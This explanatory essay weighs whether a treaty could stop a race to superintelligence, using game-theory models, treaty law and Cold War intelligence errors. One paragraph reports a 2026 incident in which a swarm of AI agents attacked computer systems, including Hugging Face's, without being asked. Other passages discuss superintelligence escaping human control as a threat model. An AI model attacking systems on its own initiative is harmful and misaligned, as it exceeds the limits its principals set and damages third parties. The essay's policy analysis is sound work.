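# Can an International Treaty Prevent a Dangerous AI Capability When Each Country Expects the Others to Build It?

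## What would the treaty forbid, and who would have to agree?

States have used treaties to restrict nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians want to do the same for the most dangerous forms of AI. The best-known proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. As of early December 2026, no such treaty exists.

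The main obstacle is an argument that governments and companies both make. They say the capability may endanger everyone, including its builder, but others will build it anyway, so whoever stops alone gives up its lead and still faces the danger.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international tools for slowing AI development. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its rival OpenAI. They wrote that competition strongly discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic had argued a month earlier that a laboratory that halts alone falls behind without achieving its safety aims, so any pause would have to be joint and verifiable, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai.

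A treaty can only address the part of the argument for building AI that depends on what others do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. A perfectly reliable treaty would settle the worry about authoritarian states but would not address his other reasons.

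### What counts as the dangerous capability

Proposals differ in what they would prohibit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly apply either definition, because there is no agreed test for "all cognitive tasks", and a system shown to meet the second definition would already have the capability the treaty was meant to prevent.

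Both drafts therefore fall back on limiting compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which inspectors can measure in arithmetic operations or chips. The drafts would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about 32 years to reach the limit, and a thousand chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. The limit is a stand-in, used because some large training runs might lead to superintelligence and nobody knows which ones.

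Some supporters of a ban would lift it once certain conditions are met. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatories, that called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

In diplomacy, "superintelligence" no longer always has the meaning given above, because President Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The White House used the term in September 2026 when it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term. But the Chinese government's own text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American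 one, has plain "AI" in the same places. Negotiators would have to agree on what the word means before they could agree on what to forbid.

Other proposals target automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable AI systems. The fear is that each generation of models would produce the next one faster than humans could check it. It is hard to say where the forbidden activity would begin. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and partly disputes a passage in which Amodei describes a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved. Amodei would draw the line by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model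 may help develop future ones. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The parties to such a rule would still reach the capability, somewhat later.

The narrowest proposals deal with particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, including biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. He thinks a shared system for testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improvement harder still, and a pause on all AI development the hardest.

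### Development, use and spread

Amodei considers a ban on use most feasible. A capability ban, which forbids developing a technology at all, requires much more of a state. Arms control has examples of each kind. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, and several of its parties went on making and storing them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, mainly restricts the spread of nuclear weapons. Five states keep theirs, and the other parties promise not to acquire any. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits developing, producing and possessing chemical weapons as well as using them.

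Which kind of rule makes sense for AI depends on what one thinks the danger is. A nerve agent in a sealed container harms nobody until a person decides to release it. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that superintelligent systems would be different because they would pursue their own objectives, outside human control. He therefore wants to prohibit their development. If he is right, a ban on use would come too late, and a ban on spread would still leave the first builder with a dangerous system. Someone who sees advanced AI as a tool that is dangerous mainly in the wrong hands can reasonably prefer rules on use or spread and regard a capability ban as excessive.

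A capability ban would also block beneficial uses of AI, because AI is dual use. The same chips and training methods, and often the same model, can serve a hospital or a weapons programme. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial capabilities, but they think the risk of extinction justifies the loss.

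### How far AI has come

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Choosing what to try next is less routine than writing code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested Claude on such choices, using difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice compared favorably with the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. The Next Web also cites METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR tracks how long a task AI can dependably finish without human help, and found that this length now doubles in about four months, where it used to take seven.

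AI has sped up research less than one might infer from these figures. In its risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. In November he still held that no AI could build its successors without people, though he thought one might soon.

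Experts disagree about whether superintelligence is near. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates of how long this will take have shortened quickly since then. Many researchers now expect human-level AI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much, but this objection is more about how quickly AI would affect the world than about the capability itself.

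The danger is equally disputed. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage, but thinks an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes many years are necessary, and Miotti sees no technical solution in sight. These differences affect what a government would accept. A government that considers superintelligence distant has little reason to accept the burdens of a ban now, while one that considers it both near and safe has a reason to build it quickly.

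### Who could build it

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top American companies. He compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. If these estimates are right, a treaty would need both the United States and China from the start, and other countries would have to join for it to work over a longer period.

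Taiwan and the Netherlands could also do much to help or hinder a ban, even without leading AI laboratories, because the production of advanced chips depends on them. Miotti notes that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that the machines for making them come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Most of the leading designs come from Nvidia in the United States. Including Taiwan in a treaty would be legally difficult, since most states do not recognise it and it cannot ordinarily join United Nations treaties. Miotti also expects chips and algorithms to improve until far smaller actors could build superintelligence, so the list of countries that matter is likely to grow.

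Companies do not sign treaties, but their cooperation matters a lot in practice. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that Amodei's plans would let a handful of laboratories in one country set the limits for everyone. A treaty would at least give other governments a formal say.

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than a treaty. They have agreed to a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and have promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

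### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiation can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing START, the 1991 treaty that reduced their long-range nuclear arsenals. A state that signs a treaty accepts the text and shows that it intends to ratify it. Ratification is the domestic act that makes the treaty binding on that state. In the United States, it requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it.

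A treaty may not bind a state as soon as it ratifies, because the treaty must first enter into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications and a further 180 days, and it entered into force more than four years after the first states signed it. Drafters can also require particular states to ratify first. If an AI treaty named both the United States and China, the United States could ratify knowing that it would not have to stop development until China had ratified too. However, any state on the list could keep the treaty from entering into force by refusing to ratify.

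The treaty then needs domestic law behind it, because most people who train AI models work for private companies. In 1998, the US Congress made it a crime for individuals to violate the chemical weapons ban. A legislature can also act without a treaty, as Congress would if it passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026.

Once the rules apply, each party needs a way to verify that the others comply, such as inspections, records of chip sales or satellite images. Large AI data centres use as much power as small cities, and Miotti argues that they are easy to track from space. But the work inside a data centre is harder to observe than the building, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.

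States can also leave a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. A state that left an AI treaty would still have its researchers and, unless the parties had arranged otherwise, its chips.

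## When is it rational to build because others will?

A government may say it must build superintelligence because its rival will. Whether that is a good reason depends on what the government would do if it knew the rival would refrain. If it would build anyway, the rival's plans don't determine its decision. If it would prefer to refrain too, its decision depends on how much it trusts the rival. If it fears the technology enough, it should refrain even if the rival builds. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish these cases.

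### An example with two countries

Two countries each choose whether to build or refrain. If only one builds and there is no catastrophe, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. Both get zero if both refrain, or if both build and avoid catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% with one builder and 12% with two. In a catastrophe, each country loses C, no matter who caused it. The units are arbitrary, so C = 100 means only that catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing the race.

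A country that builds alone has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing C, so its average payoff is 9 − 0.1C. The country that refrains has an average payoff of −9 − 0.1C, because it loses the race if its rival's project succeeds and shares the catastrophe if the project fails. If both build, each has an average payoff of −0.12C.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Build alone | Both refrain | Both build | Refrain while rival builds | Best choice |
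|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0 | −6 | −14 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 100 | −1 | 0 | −12 | −19 | Build if the rival's chance of building is above 1 in 8 |
| 200 | −11 | 0 | −24 | −29 | Build if the rival's chance of building is above 11 in 16 |
| 500 | −41 | 0 | −60 | −59 | Refrain, whatever the rival does |

At C = 50 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whether its rival refrains (4 rather than 0) or builds (−6 rather than −14), so both build and get −6, when both could have had 0 by refraining. At C = 100 and C = 200 they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to refrain if the other refrains and to build if the other builds. At C = 500, a country whose rival builds loses slightly more by building too than by refraining.

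In the assurance game, a country has to estimate the probability q that its rival will build. Building has an expected payoff of (1 − q)(9 − 0.1C) − 0.12Cq. Refraining has an expected payoff of q(−9 − 0.1C), since the payoff is zero when both countries refrain. The difference, 9 − 0.1C + 0.08Cq, is the advantage of building, and it is positive when q is greater than (0.1C − 9) ÷ (0.08C). This threshold is 1/8 for C = 100 and 11/16 for C = 200. It reaches zero at C = 90, below which building is always best, and one at C = 450, above which refraining is always best.

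A treaty would need to do different things in the two cases. At C = 100, two countries that both want mutual restraint will still build if each sees a 13% chance that the other is cheating, so the treaty mainly has to give each country confidence in the other's restraint. At C = 50, that confidence doesn't help, because a country certain of its rival's restraint does best by building. The treaty would have to penalize building. A penalty greater than 4 would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty greater than 8 would make refraining best whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw the same distinction in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) between verification, which informs each side about the other, and enforcement, which changes what a cheater can expect to gain.

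A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game are easy to confuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the first term because any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks defeat, but that is equally true in an assurance game. A call for a joint slowdown, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, does not show which game is being played either, because players in both games would welcome an agreement that bound everyone.

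The example leaves out a great deal, and its result depends heavily on the extra danger from a second builder, which it sets at two percentage points but nobody has measured. If a second builder added no danger, building would always be the best reply to a rival that builds, however bad the catastrophe. If it added ten points, there would no longer be an assurance game, because building would be best below C = 90 and refraining would be best above it, whatever the rival did.

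The other is the harm from losing the race. Some governments may think that domination by a rival would be as bad as the catastrophe. If the harm from losing is 100 and C is also 100, the threshold falls from 1 in 8 to 1 in 89, so a suspicion of just over 1% is enough to justify building.

The example also assumes that the countries are identical, choose once and simultaneously, and agree about the risks. It leaves out slower or safer ways to build, and any benefit to the world if both succeed. Published models drop some of these simplifications.

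### Models that lead to a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's care is s, the project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

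In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that takes slightly less care raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But taking less care also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. These two effects balance at a care level of s = μ ÷ (e × n). With μ = 1 and two fully hostile teams (e = 1), each chooses a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams is halved, both choose complete safety.

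If each of the two hostile teams learns its own skill, or both teams' skills, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When skills are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

In this model, no team can choose not to build AI, and fully hostile teams consider a disaster no worse than a rival's success. The results therefore concern how recklessly teams act in a race that is already under way, and provide little evidence about whether they could agree to stop.

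In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) allow the type of game to vary. Two countries are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of winning, where x is less than one half.

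Accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, they are in an assurance game. If, for illustration, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, accelerating is worth 16, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when c, the harm from the shared danger, rises above 16. Caution is never the best response to an accelerating rival, because Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country to accelerate adds no further danger. They also assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. "Cooperation" in their model means that both countries keep developing it at an ordinary pace, which restricts them much less than a capability ban would.

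In other models, a race follows more directly from the assumptions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses ground if its rival does not, so both reduce safety to the minimum. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control over AI lies in the future. But the formula for security has no term for catastrophe, so it could hardly produce any other result. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that it leads to mutual sabotage.

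### Models in which restraint can hold

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that care above all about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant both assumptions but argue that they count against racing. A technology able to overpower a nuclear-armed state would also threaten its builder if it escaped control. Rivals who saw it coming would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even if neither happened, the few people in command of the system would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

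Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint, and that the race is a "trust dilemma", or assurance game. In their illustration, each state receives 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. If q is the probability that the rival races, racing is worth 2(1 − q) + q and refraining is worth 10(1 − q), so racing is better only if q is above 8/9. They infer that even verification that is far from perfect could sustain an agreement.

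That inference depends on the payoffs, which they chose as an illustration. The example above with C = 100 is also an assurance game, and its threshold is 1 in 8. So we can't tell how good the inspectors would have to be just from knowing that the race is an assurance game.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a situation in which building is rational. In their example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it does not. It regards Chinese domination as no better than loss of control. A state concerned only with its own survival would accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% risk. This is probably the clearest case for building because others will, and it depends on equating defeat with extinction. Katzke and Futerman reply that neither state would want to build if it were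 confident that the other would not, so an agreement could remove the reason for building by reducing the 20% risk.

Supporters of racing doubt that such confidence could last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement would be very unstable, because breaking out of it would be easy and a country that fell months behind might never catch up. The commentator Hunter Ash added that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that refrained would have nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

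*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, quotes both men and replies to Ash that the probability matters only in combination with the stakes. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make mutual restraint stable, which is the same boundary as C = 90 in the example. The post adds that how bad losing would be has no effect on whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since that depends on what a country would do if its rival refrained. This is correct but only partly answers Ash, because how bad losing would be does affect how much suspicion a country can tolerate. If defeat is dreadful enough, restraint can collapse almost as easily in an assurance game as in a prisoner's dilemma.

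In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that can either pause to maximise safety or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. They express the loss from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, their formulas imply that both race if this multiple is below about 1.6, and that each pauses whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between these values they are in an assurance game, where each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who would win also makes pausing more attractive.

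These boundaries are far lower than the example's 90 and 450, even after allowing for its prize of 10, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of the prize, and racing against a rival that pauses raises this only to 82%. The model's moratorium is therefore closer to careful development than to renouncing the technology. The 15% figure is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys where between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. These points don't make the mathematics wrong, but they make the low boundaries weak evidence about a permanent ban.

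### Leaders and laggards

The United States and China differ, and a lead by either would change the calculation. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. In the winner-takes-all case, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that the leader should pause, even against a racing rival, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader pauses, the laggard should keep racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between the two ratios, the leader's pause gives the laggard its best chance to overtake, so a treaty could fail even if the stronger country sincerely wanted it.

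How dangerous a laggard is depends on how far behind it is and how hostile it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a new technology immediately or wait until they understand its risks better. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky version unless it catches up. A fiercely hostile laggard that is fairly close will use a risky version for a chance of winning, and the danger to both states falls if it catches up. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American frontier. If that counts as close, relations between the two governments may matter as much as the gap.

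Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. When a technology is so dangerous that nobody will use it, making it somewhat safer may lead a state to risk using it.

A leader might instead share other discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up one kind of technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* and found that it can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by leaving it. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

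### When one win ends the contest

Rivals often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they expect to meet again. A country that breaks a trade agreement may profit briefly and then face tariffs for years. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each side cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. This threat can keep both sides cooperating if they care enough about the future and do not know when the game will end. The threat fails if they know which round is last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

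The race to AGI may end as soon as one country wins it. Abraham and colleagues modelled this by giving AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round. The earlier figures, in which accelerating alone was worth 16, illustrate their result. Suppose the shared harm from the danger is 10, and the two countries gain the same from their existing AI whether or not they accelerate. If a country cheats and AGI arrives in that same round, it gains 6 overall. If AGI does not arrive, the rival accelerates too, so the cheater loses its advantage and still bears the harm of 10. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5%.

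A "round" here is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond to it. The threat of a renewed race can keep countries in an agreement while AGI seems distant, but it becomes a weaker deterrent as AGI gets closer, because a cheater may win before the others can respond. The model may overstate how stable agreements are, because it assumes that the chance of AGI arriving in a given round doesn't depend on how fast countries work. If cheating also makes AGI arrive sooner, it becomes more tempting.

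Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, obtained more hopeful results from a race without a finishing line. Their players are two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company continuously chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. As long as the leading company's AI is ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

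When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In a middle range, racing and "pacing", meaning advancing only as fast as safety does, are both equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but unrestrained racing is not. In the middle range, two companies can be stuck in a race that neither wants. In one numerical case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. It would earn more if both paced, but it cannot make its rival pace by slowing down alone.

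A grim trigger works in this model because a company that takes the lead earns higher profits but does not put its rival out of the contest. The rival can speed up again and make the cheater's future more dangerous and less profitable. Whether this threat would work between states depends largely on whether superintelligence would end their competition or give one of them a temporary advantage. If it would end the competition, as many supporters of racing believe, the threat of future punishment would do little to deter cheating when it is most needed.

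Secrecy also weakens the threat. AI companies often have more capable systems than the ones they release, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before each company can see what the other has built. A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but they studied a different kind of information. The teams in their model learn how skilled their rivals are before making their only choice, and have no agreement to protect. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival has sped up, and can respond. A treaty would ideally reveal whether a country is complying without revealing how good its AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how to do this as a central research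 problem for verification.

### More than two states

Most of these models have two players, and universal restraint becomes less likely with more. If five states each have a 90% chance of refraining and decide independently, the chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one builds. To reduce that risk to 10%, each state would need about a 98% chance of refraining.

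A country may also have reason to build when it faces more rivals, even if each is equally reliable. In the example with C = 100, a country should refrain if it faces one rival that is 90% reliable, because a 10% chance of cheating is below the threshold of 1 in 8. Against two such rivals, the chance that at least one builds is 19%, so the country should build. The two-country threshold applies only roughly to three countries, but it suggests that an agreement could be stable between the United States and China and then fail when a third state became able to build.

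In reality, the states' decisions would not be independent. States that react to the same warning or rely on the same inspectors will tend to comply together, which would make the 41% an overestimate. On the other hand, one state's defection could lead the others to defect. A small state may also need chips from the countries it would be defying, so the parties are not all equally able to build.

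### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

The models assume that players calculate correctly. Economists have tested how people behave when a group must act together to avoid a disaster, mostly with climate change in mind. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten people play such a game for real money. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each to a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of 150 chips, each player lost €15.

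When the players knew that the threshold was 150, fear of falling short turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the group would otherwise reach exactly 150, a player who withholds a €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that cooperation was virtually assured to succeed when the threshold was known. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

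In another version, players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each extra chip then reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who bought it, plus the usual €0.05. A selfish player would not spend €1 to gain €0.20, although the chip was worth €2 to the group. The prisoner's dilemma returned and cooperation broke down. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which sums up this line of research, describes catastrophe under an uncertain threshold as all but guaranteed. Even so, people cooperated more than they did when there was no threshold.

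Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would switch abruptly from success to failure once uncertainty about the threshold passed a certain level, and they confirmed this in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With the stakes described here, that level would be a range of possible thresholds about 16 chips wide. A player who withholds a €1 chip loses more than they save only if the range is narrower than that.

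If the results carry over to AI, disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be is less of an obstacle than disagreement about which system would cause one. At present, it is very uncertain which system that would be. The compute limit in MIRI's draft treaty would give inspectors a clear threshold to check, but it would not remove this uncertainty. A government could believe, quite possibly correctly, that a training run slightly over the limit was almost certainly harmless.

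The experiments are only a limited guide to how governments would behave. The players risked a few euros each, and they all accepted the experimenter's word that the disaster was real. Governments have more at stake and more time to negotiate, and they can inspect one another and punish cheats. They also disagree about whether the danger exists. The biggest difference is that contributions in the laboratory added up, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. If a single superintelligence project is enough to cause a catastrophe, restraint by the other countries cannot make up for the one that builds.

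## Are countries right about what their rivals will do?

In an assurance game, even a moderate overestimate of the chance that a rival will build can start a race that neither side wants. American officials made much larger overestimates during the Second World War and again in the 1950s.

### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the process behind the atomic bomb, in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The German army started a uranium programme within weeks and could draw on Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists. In May 1942, James Conant, who helped direct the American effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

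By then the German army had handed most of the work to a civilian research council, having decided early in 1942 that the research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. The German project cost about 8 million Reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Physicists in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, while Heisenberg's team was still trying to produce one in the spring of 1945.

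The Americans learned in November 1944 that Germany was far behind in building a bomb, when an intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left a few weeks later, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

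Conant's fear was reasonable given what he could know in 1942. But by late 1944 the project had taken on other purposes, including defeating Japan, and the news from Strasbourg did not slow it.

### The bomber and missile gaps

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, foreign observers counted 28 new Soviet long-range bombers. According to the usual account, they had seen only 18 planes, ten of which flew past, circled out of sight and returned with the other eight. American analysts projected that the Soviet Union might have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, and in 1956 Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields that July and found far fewer bombers than expected. The Soviet heavy-bomber force levelled off at around 200, while the United States built more than 700 B-52s.

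The missile gap followed the same course. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he kept the flights secret, so he could not use the photographs to answer his critics. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

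By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the American estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably four. The United States already had dozens of intercontinental missiles, and more missiles on submarines.

Kennedy's government kept building missiles anyway, and by 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now visibly behind, tried to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then began a large build-up of its own. By 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States, probably in part because the Americans had built up their own force in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

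In both cases, analysts worked out what a rival could do and treated that as a guide to what it would do. Some also stood to gain from high estimates. The US Air Force, which would receive the new bombers and missiles, generally gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy.

Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The Soviet Union also secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons. So we can't infer from two famous false alarms how often governments exaggerate the threat from a rival.

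### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China clearly wants to use AI widely and to match the best American models. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is much less clear whether China wants to be the first to build superintelligence.

Several Chinese companies talk as if they are trying to build superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", and its share price soared, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Other Chinese companies are interested in automated AI research. *Trump on superintelligence* (Thibodeau, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's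 chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

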